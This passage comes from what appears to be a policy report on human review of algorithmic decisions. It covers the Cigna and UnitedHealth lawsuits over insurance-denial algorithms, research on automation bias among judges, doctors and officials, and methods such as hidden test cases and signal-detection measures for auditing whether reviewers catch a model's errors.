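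That promise is central to the lawsuit. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's argument that it kept the promise because doctors used the software. He wrote that the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also lets only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge wrote that, on the patients' account, doctors could not even oversee the algorithm at 1.2 seconds a request.

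The judge had to assume that the patients' account was true. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that a ruling at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their claims about the software, because Cigna gave evidence that it had not used PxDx on their requests and they had no evidence that it had.

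No court had settled the facts by late August 2026. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October for class certification, which would let them represent everyone in the same position, and that the last written arguments on that question be due in March 2027. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar lawsuit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

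### UnitedHealth and the cost of disagreeing

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another American insurer, is more about what happens to staff who depart from a prediction. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to project how long patients will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and the families of patients who have died accuse UnitedHealth of using the program to cut off coverage, although their insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

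According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. An employee with that target would have almost no freedom to disagree with the algorithm, however much time they had to read the file.

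UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In the trade publication Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said nH Predict is a guide that helps the company tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage depends on the federal Medicare criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

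The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided who is right, but its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, is a useful guide to what evidence would help. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about this care, going back to November 2017, before it began using the program. It must also hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. If the staff's targets changed when the program arrived, we could learn more from that about their freedom to disagree than from the code.

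The court also cited a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it, because denials could also have risen if staff made each decision themselves but applied the insurer's criteria more strictly.

The case was still at an early stage in summer 2026. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose their experts on class certification. In August, the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could still add a defence based on insurance prices filed with regulators, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

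### Targets and queues

Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The company also set times for work that required more reading. In early 2022 these were four minutes to approve or refuse expensive care in advance and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision, according to a later ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a doctors' organisation. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues writing that they could not do good work on such cases in four minutes.

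A target for files per hour can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the system, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the benefits office expects ten files an hour. Upholding a flag takes 4 minutes, while clearing one takes 14, because the reviewer has to find the evidence and write a justification. If six of the ten flags are wrong, a reviewer who decides every file correctly needs 100 minutes and misses the target. A colleague who upholds all ten meets it in 40 minutes, but takes benefits from six people who were entitled to them.

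The office could remove part of the difference by requiring the same written reasons for both answers. It should also drop the hourly target, or at least keep it out of pay and performance reviews. A queue counter on the screen has a similar effect to a target, since agreeing is the quickest way to reduce the number. Managers need to know how long the queue is, but reviewers don't need to see it while reading a file.

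The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who oversee platforms' automated systems protection against dismissal, but this helps only partly. An employer that never dismisses anyone for disagreeing can still give the bonus to the person who clears the most files.

### Why no law sets a number of minutes

In the Cigna ruling, the judge inferred from the 1.2-second review time that doctors could not be overseeing the software, but did not set a minimum time for oversight. Maryland's insurance regulator took a similar approach when ProPublica asked about PxDx, answering that medical directors who merely rubber-stamp the software's output would find it hard to meet the state's requirement to be objective and flexible.

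Two state laws also regulate what the reviewer does but set no minimum time for the review. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying care as medically unnecessary and requires a licensed professional to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgement. The laws on automated decisions described earlier set no minimum time either.

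A fixed minimum review time would be hard to set well. Ten minutes is more than a reviewer needs to notice that a claimant sent the same form twice, but far too little to check a self-employed person's accounts. Reviewers could also comply by leaving a file open while they did something else.

Time is still useful as evidence, including under Colorado's rules, but mainly for showing that a reviewer did not read a file. If a log shows that someone closed a 12-page file after 20 seconds, they did not read it. A logged time of 45 minutes is weaker evidence that they did, because they may have left the file open while doing something else.

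### Choices for the benefits office

The office is short of 650 hours a month. It can find more hours, review fewer flags or make people wait.

| Choice | Full reviews a month | Reviewer hours | What happens to the other flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff | 1,000 | 750 | There are none |
| Higher threshold | 133 | 100 | The model no longer raises them |
| Tiers by severity | 133 | 100 | They do not affect anyone's benefit |
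| Delay | 133 | 100 | 867 join the queue every month |

Adding staff would mean hiring about five more full-time reviewers. At €40 an hour, the additional 650 hours would cost the public €26,000 a month. If a wrong flag costs a claimant €300 on average, the 600 wrong flags would cost claimants €180,000 a month that they are entitled to, so the extra reviewers would save claimants more than they cost the public if they caught at least 15% of the errors.

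Naito doubts that hiring more reviewers will help, because the material to review can grow by a percentage every year while staff numbers grow by a fixed amount. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the staff delays the problem by only 2.6 years. But Naito limits this argument to fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit more material. The benefits office decides how many flags its model raises, so hiring could work there if managers don't respond by lowering the threshold for a flag.

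Raising the threshold costs the office money instead. Suppose the office keeps only the 133 highest-scoring flags, and 93 of them are right. It would then go on paying 307 incorrect claims that the model flags today, but the number of people it wrongly flags would fall from 600 to 40. Before raising the threshold, the office should look for wrong flags that it can prevent without making anyone worse off. If 200 of them arise because wage data arrive a month late, the office can save 150 hours of review by waiting for the data before running the model.

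With tiers, the office spends its time where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags would stop someone's entire benefit. Reviewing them properly takes 75 of the office's 100 hours. The other 25 hours are enough to review 33 of the 900 smaller cases, which the office should pick at random. It then pays the remaining 867 claims in full. Spreading the 25 hours over all 900 would give each case 100 seconds, much as Cigna's doctors gave very little time to cheap tests. The office should rank cases by what the claimant would lose, not by the model's score, and remember that a €40 cut can be serious for someone with no savings.

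Delaying reviews works only if the surge in flags is temporary. If 867 flags join the queue each month, about 5,200 people will be waiting after six months, and someone who joins then will wait more than three years. If the office suspends payments while they wait, claimants go without the money, and 60 per cent of them have done nothing wrong. If it keeps paying, it bears the cost at first, but may later demand the money back from people who have spent it.

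The office will probably need to combine these choices. For example, it could fix the late wage data, which would leave 800 flags, and hire two more reviewers, which would bring the available time to 360 hours. That is enough for 480 full reviews, so it would also raise the threshold until the model flags no more than 480 claims a month. If the model flags more, the office should keep paying the extra claims until a reviewer has had 45 minutes for each.

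## How far reviewers follow the machine

A reviewer with 45 minutes, the claimant's bank statements and the authority to disagree may still uphold a wrong flag because the model raised it. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called "automation bias", since the 1990s, first in flight simulators and later among doctors, judges and officials. They have found that reviewers do not always defer to the model. Some accept nearly every output, while others mostly ignore the tool, or follow it more readily for some groups of people than for others.

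Much of the evidence on public decisions comes from studies of simple formulas that add up points for facts such as age and previous convictions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, found only one criminal-justice body, Pennsylvania's parole board, that used a more advanced form of machine learning. The older studies are still useful because a reviewer who sees only the words "high risk" is in much the same position with either kind of software.

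### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, such as by upholding a wrong flag. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if the model flags a claimant's income, the reviewer may check the income carefully and never notice that the office has recorded two children instead of three.

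The classic experiment is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), who had 80 students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted accurate gauges, students followed the recommendation in about 65 per cent of cases. People still cite these numbers in debates about AI, although they come from students in a 1990s simulator who faced no real consequences for mistakes.

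Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. People with several tasks attend to whatever seems most useful to check, and checking a system that is usually right seldom reveals an error. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in both experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

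Inattention is partly reasonable when errors are rare. If one output in 200 is wrong and each check takes 45 minutes, a reviewer works 150 hours on average to find one error. In the benefits office, where 600 of 1,000 flags are wrong, a reviewer who checks properly finds an error in most files and so has good reason to keep checking. We should therefore expect reviewers to defer most where the system is most accurate, which makes its few errors there less likely to be caught.

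In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 CVs with the help of AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately. Those with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved, an effect that came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. An organisation that upgrades its model shouldn't assume that its reviewers will go on checking as before, though one experiment isn't enough reason to buy a worse model.

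A reviewer who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice isn't necessarily biased, because they might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. The measure comes from Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of clinical software.

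*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI assistance. This is a share of the errors, not of the scans, so if a clinician made 11 errors in 100 scans, automation bias would explain five of them. The figure also leaves out any errors that the AI prevented.

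### Whether experts defer less

Researchers often recruit participants online because judges and caseworkers are busy. In 2019 Green and Chen asked about 550 such people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial. People who saw a risk score predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the score alone, so departing from the score made their predictions less accurate on balance. In another experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cover, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice.

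None of these people had training in the task or had to face the defendant. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that this may matter a good deal. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, whereas several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that found bias among experts doing their usual task.

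That count covers a few studies and doesn't show that expertise protects reviewers. The American hospital clinicians described earlier were working in their own field, yet their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they saw the skewed model's output.

There have been few experiments with language models so far. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the doctors who received error-free advice. Because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, the gap reflects both the harm from the errors and the loss of helpful advice. Still, 20 hours of training did not fully protect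 the doctors from the errors, and few benefits offices would give their reviewers that much.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

### Dutch officials and selective adherence

Reviewers may also accept advice mainly when it fits what they already believe about a group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc called this selective adherence and tested it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants chose which of several teachers should lose their contract. They saw a prediction that one teacher would perform poorly, and other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were told that the prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert.

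In the first experiment, 605 members of the public followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so there was no sign of special trust in machines. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a poor prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

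The third experiment put the same task to 1,345 civil servants. They didn't favour the algorithm either, but they showed no selective adherence. It is therefore wrong to cite the study as proof that officials defer selectively, since only members of the public did so. The researchers suggest that the childcare-benefits scandal had just made Dutch officials unusually alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though an official may be more careful when answering a survey during a scandal than when working through a full queue two years later.

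These results also complicate the comparison between machine and human advice that discussions of automation bias usually rely on. If people follow a human expert's bad advice as often as they follow bad advice from software, replacing the software with a colleague's recommendation won't make the reviewer more independent.

### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory tool

The largest test of whether reviewers correct discriminatory advice comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023.

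The researchers had 528 ordinary people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" version left out both inputs.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair tool's grades and 477 saw the generic tool's. All the professionals earned more if the person they chose did well in the sums or repaid more of the money. The researchers told users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

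The professionals did not follow either tool very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when one applicant's overall grade was clearly better, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the grades.

Yet the tools did change who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone slightly disfavoured men. Those who used the fair tool did not, while those who used the generic tool discriminated against women and against Italians. Professionals who said they preferred men or Germans still tended to choose them when using the fair tool.

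Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to follow a machine even when it does better, rather than automation bias. This fairly describes the 55 per cent, but it could mislead someone designing a review. A tool can barely influence the average choice and still shift hundreds of choices in the same direction. No single reviewer would notice this, and an auditor who looked only at how often reviewers agreed with the tool would probably be reassured.

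The experiment also matters because Article 14 of the AI Act relies partly on overseers staying aware of automation bias. These professionals knew from the warning that the generic tool used gender and nationality, but still followed it as much as others followed the fair one. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the tool. The professionals never met an applicant and the "job" was adding up numbers, so the effects may differ in size in real hiring.

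### What a score adds to a judge's decision

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that an agreement rate reveals little by itself. The judge at a first hearing there decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or only sign a promise to return (a signature bond). A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or reoffend, and another set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation.

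The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case but decided at random whether to show it to the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts used to calculate these shares.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
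| Formula recommended cash bail, judge did not require it | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Formula recommended a signature bond, judge required cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's choice matched the formula's recommendation 70 per cent of the time even when the judge had not seen it, presumably because both were based on the same criminal record. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, or one case in 18. An auditor who saw only the right-hand column might mistakenly conclude that the judge deferred to the formula three times out of four.

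The recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who would have caused no trouble. The judge therefore protected people by disagreeing with it. An early analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women whatever their risk, and stricter for men the formula classified as risky. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the later results hold across gender and race, so the early finding may have been due to chance.

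The trial may understate how strongly the judge would respond to recommendations if they came with every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive as the share of cases with a recommendation rises. But the trial could instead overstate the response. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that people responded less to advice they saw all the time than to advice that appeared only in selected cases.

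Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this trial and other American studies that scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the effect of a sentencing score faded over time. They think this should calm fears of automation bias. It probably should for judges, who have secure status, hear the defendant's lawyer and decide in public. But a benefits clerk on a temporary contract has none of these advantages. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which having to answer to others reduced automation bias.

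Judges do respond to a score when it makes a decision safer for them. Albright, an economist, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. The results fit the idea that judges who release someone on the formula's advice will get less of the blame if that person reoffends. Inattention isn't the cause, so paying closer attention wouldn't help. In a benefits office, a reviewer may fear being blamed for a later fraud if they clear a flag without the model's support, but can point to the model if they uphold it.

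### Overrides that make decisions worse

Reviewers who disagree with the machine may be wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain. It examines whether those overrides reduced misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests.

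A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one by releasing fewer people, so the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, they compared those 70 with the 70 the algorithm rated lowest-risk. Some of the algorithm's 70 were people the judge had detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The economists used this variation to estimate how the detained defendants in each risk group would have behaved.

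On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating facts about the offence. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, addiction and money, and the weaker ones gave more to demographic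 factors such as race. Both groups had similar amounts of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar pattern in hiring at firms that used a test to grade applicants for jobs in which people typically stayed about three months. Carrier Management (2015) reports that recruiters sometimes chose a middling "yellow" candidate over a "green" one. When firms later hired the green candidates they had passed over for other openings, those hires stayed about 8 per cent longer than the yellows chosen first. The more a manager departed from the test's recommendations, the sooner that manager's hires left.

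The judge in Dane County did better than the formula, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two places used different tools and the studies measured different things. The Dane County study measured whether the judge required cash bail from the right people, and the other measured whether a judge's choices reduced misconduct at a fixed release rate. Whether an override helps depends on how good the tool is and who overrides it, so a policy of simply telling reviewers to disagree more could easily do harm.

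These studies also define a good decision narrowly. An employee who stays for a long time isn't necessarily the best one, and an arrest isn't proof of an offence. Someone may also have a right to an explanation or a hearing even if it has no effect on misconduct. The findings are evidence against the claim that discretion makes predictions more accurate, but they have little bearing on the other reasons for human review.

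### Overrides that favour one group

Reviewers can create a disparity that was not in the model's output, even if every correction they make is right. Suppose 300 of the benefits office's 600 wrong flags concern people born abroad and 300 concern people born in the country. If reviewers clear only 60 of the wrong flags on people born abroad but 150 of those on people born in the country, 240 people born abroad wrongly lose money, compared with 150 others.

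Kentucky introduced a pretrial score to reform its bail system. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) cites a study that found a similar disparity between richer and poorer defendants.

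Uneven overrides can also narrow a gap between groups. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a score when they decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Cheng and colleagues estimated in 2022 that following the score alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9 points. To tell whether its reviewers add or remove discrimination, an organisation therefore has to examine overrides by group and determine which were right, since a smaller gap can come from new mistakes.

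### Staff who noticed wrong scores

Allegheny County also provided one of the few field tests in which a system gave wrong scores by accident. Because of a technical fault, the system miscalculated some of the inputs and showed staff scores that were too high or too low. The staff did not know which scores were affected.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff changed their behaviour after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

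This is the best evidence here that ordinary public employees can catch a machine's errors in their daily work. The staff could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. They could also detect a miscalculated input because the records showed a different history from the one the score implied. The study provides less evidence about whether staff can catch a score that is calculated correctly but wrong about a particular family, as many false positives are.

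### When reviewers almost never disagree

Reviewers very rarely override some European systems, and critics often cite this as proof of automation bias. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to official figures publicised by the digital-rights group Panoptykon. In Catalonia, prison staff reportedly departed from RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in 3.2 per cent of cases. Spanish police use VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner, and an audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept its rating in about 95 per cent of cases.

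A low override rate may only mean that the system is usually right, as with the conscientious loan officer earlier. But it limits how many wrong outputs the reviewers can have corrected, because they can't have corrected more outputs than they changed. Dividing the override rate by the share of outputs that were wrong gives the highest possible catch rate. The error rates in this table are invented.

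| System | Override rate | Most errors corrected if 5% of outputs were wrong | Most errors corrected if 20% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | 0.58% | 12% | 3% |
| RisCanvi | 3.2% | 64% | 16% |
| VioGén | about 5% | 100% | 25% |

The Polish figure is hard to defend, because software that sorts people by a short interview is unlikely to be right 99 times out of 100. But automation bias may not have been why clerks so rarely overruled it. Panoptykon reported that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their superiors, and believed the computer was objective. Training on bias would have addressed only the last of these.

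The Spanish figure is more ambiguous. Officers may raise VioGén's rating but not lower it, so the 95 per cent includes cases in which an officer thought the rating was too high. It also includes cases in which the officer would have chosen the same level alone, as the judge in Dane County often did. To separate these cases from deference, the police could ask officers to record their own rating before they see the software's.

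A high override rate isn't reassuring either, as the mid-Atlantic judges show. In the benefits office, 60 per cent of the flags are wrong, but reviewers could overturn exactly 60 per cent and still make many mistakes. If they chose at random, they would clear 360 of the 600 wrong flags and 240 of the 400 right ones.

### Getting reviewers to judge for themselves

In these studies, warnings and general training did little to stop reviewers from following the machine. The European professionals followed a tool that they knew could lead them to discriminate, and the doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI. Training on how a particular tool fails may work better, but that would need to be tested separately.

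Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation looks more promising. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Designers call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think when it would be easier to accept the output.

Reviewers also need to know when the organisation wants them to override the machine. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend guidelines on when to override, a way for reviewers to justify their overrides, and data on each reviewer's performance and biases. In the bail study, the better judges did well by using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. A benefits office could therefore tell its reviewers to override when they find a document the model didn't have, and to be wary of overriding because a claimant reminds them of last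 week's fraud case.

A reviewer who decides before seeing the machine's flag has less help knowing where to look, and may spend the 45 minutes on rent receipts when the problem is a wage slip. The office could tell the reviewer that the question is about income, but hide the score and the word "incorrect" until the reviewer has written down what the wage records and bank statements show.

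## Measure whether the review corrects wrong decisions

The benefits office could hide the score at first, allow 45 minutes for each file and train its reviewers well, and still not know whether they correct wrong flags. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to find out. An auditor can use a checklist, with questions such as whether the organisation has told reviewers about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. This is inexpensive, but an office could meet every item on the list and still leave most errors uncorrected. The auditor can instead test whether reviewers detect wrong outputs and override them. This costs more and takes some expertise, and the office may have to repeat it when the model or the staff change. A small version needs only closed files, a few experienced caseworkers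 and some arithmetic.

### Override rate, catch rate and wrongful-override rate

Suppose reviewers see N outputs, of which W are wrong. They change C of the wrong outputs and F of the right ones.

- Override rate = (C + F) ÷ N, the share of all outputs they change.
- Catch rate = C ÷ W, the share of wrong outputs they correct.
- Wrongful-override rate = F ÷ (N − W), the share of right outputs they change.

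Most organisations know only the override rate, because they can calculate it without finding out which outputs were wrong. In the benefits office, 600 of the 1,000 monthly flags are wrong. If reviewers overturn 50 flags, the override rate is 5 per cent. Even if all 50 were wrong, the reviewers caught only 50 of the 600 wrong flags, a catch rate of 8.3 per cent, and 550 wrong flags stand. If 10 of the 50 were right, the catch rate is 6.7 per cent (40 of 600), the wrongful-override rate is 2.5 per cent (10 of the 400 correct flags), and 560 wrong flags stand.

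The override rate equals the model's error rate times the share of errors that reviewers catch, plus the share of outputs that are correct times the rate at which reviewers wrongly override them. The office can therefore learn little from the override rate until it knows how often the model is wrong.

### Audit the flags that reviewers upheld

To find the error rate, experienced caseworkers have to decide a sample of cases again. They need the full evidence and 45 minutes for each file, and they should not see the flag or the original decision. Most of the errors are among the flags that reviewers upheld. Managers would miss these if they checked only the overrides, which they may be tempted to do because overrides are few and look unusual.

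Suppose the office re-examines all 50 overturned flags and a random 100 of the 950 upheld ones, and finds that 40 of the overturned flags and 59 of the 100 sampled upheld flags were wrong. If 59 per cent of all 950 upheld flags were wrong, the review missed about 560 errors, and its catch rate is 40 ÷ (40 + 560), or 6.7 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the catch rate is between about 6 and 8 per cent.

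The audit takes about 112 hours, more than the office spends on reviewing in a month, so the office may have to spread the work over a quarter. It also has to repay the 59 claimants.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for those institutions, recommends sampling decision logs, for instance 10 per cent of them, across different kinds of outcome. A log can show that a reviewer upheld a flag after opening two documents, but the auditor has to read the documents to know whether the decision was right.

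*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates checks on US food benefits, illustrates why upheld cases should be checked again. In the simulation, a case flagged by the AI gets no ordinary review afterwards, so an error remains if the first reviewer fails to correct it. Ordinary reviewers could still find errors the AI had missed, so failed corrections weakened the combination of AI and ordinary review more than missed errors did.

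An audit cannot replace reviewing each flag, because the ICO's draft guidance page *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) does not count ad hoc spot checks as meaningful involvement.

### Run hidden test cases

An audit finds errors only after people have lost money. The office can test reviewers without putting a claimant at risk by hiding test cases among the real files. Each test case has a known right answer and a wrong machine decision, so the office can see whether reviewers notice the error.

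1. Choose closed claims with a settled answer, for example because wage records later confirmed the claimant's income. Have two caseworkers confirm each answer independently, then replace names and other identifying details.
2. Attach a wrong flag to 40 of the claims and a right flag to another 40, so that the test measures wrongful overrides too.
3. Mark the files so that the payment system ignores them but reviewers cannot tell them apart. No letter may go out and no real payment may change.
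4. Add the files to the normal queue over several weeks, with the usual time limit.
5. Count the wrong flags that reviewers overturned and the right flags that they overturned.

Before it starts, the office should write down the sample size and the result it would accept. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, calls for a documented test plan with a sampling method, target accuracy rates and tolerances. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only if this affects no individual and does not worsen the reviewers' performance. At 6 minutes each, the 80 files take 8 of the office's 100 hours. The office should add those hours so that real claimants don't get even less attention.

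Suppose reviewers overturn 4 of the 40 wrong flags, a catch rate of 10 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with this result. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 4 out of 40, this gives a range of about 4 to 23 per cent. The result is strong evidence that reviewers catch fewer than half the errors, but it cannot distinguish a catch rate of 5 per cent from one of 20 per cent. If the office redesigns the screen and reviewers then catch 8 out of 40, the improvement may be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, the office would need about 200 wrong flags before the change and another 200 after it.

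The test is even less precise for individual reviewers. If five reviewers get eight wrong flags each, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 10 per cent has a 43 per cent chance of catching none. The Wilson interval also treats the 40 results as independent. If one reviewer made all four catches, the range for the office is wider than the one the formula gives.

The test result should roughly match the office's ordinary figures. Its reviewers overturn so few flags that they cannot be catching more than 8.3 per cent of real errors, which is close to the 4 out of 40 they caught in the test. If they had caught 20 out of 40, it would probably mean that they had recognised the test files or that the planted errors were too easy.

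### Separate poor detection from reluctance to disagree

A low catch rate has at least two possible causes. Reviewers may be unable to tell wrong flags from right ones, or they may suspect that a flag is wrong but want overwhelming evidence before they overturn it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures these two causes separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to judge how well people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

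Sensitivity, written d′, describes how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, describes how much evidence they want before they disagree. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for checking AI work:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful-override rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful-override rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means reviewers overturn correct flags as readily as incorrect ones. A positive c means they lean towards accepting flags. Because z is infinite at 0 and 100 per cent, the usual correction for small tests adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

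Suppose the reviewers who caught 4 of the 40 wrong flags also overturned 1 of the 40 right ones. With the correction, d′ is about 0.6, which means they can tell wrong flags from right ones a little, and c is about 1.5, which means they are very reluctant to overturn a flag.

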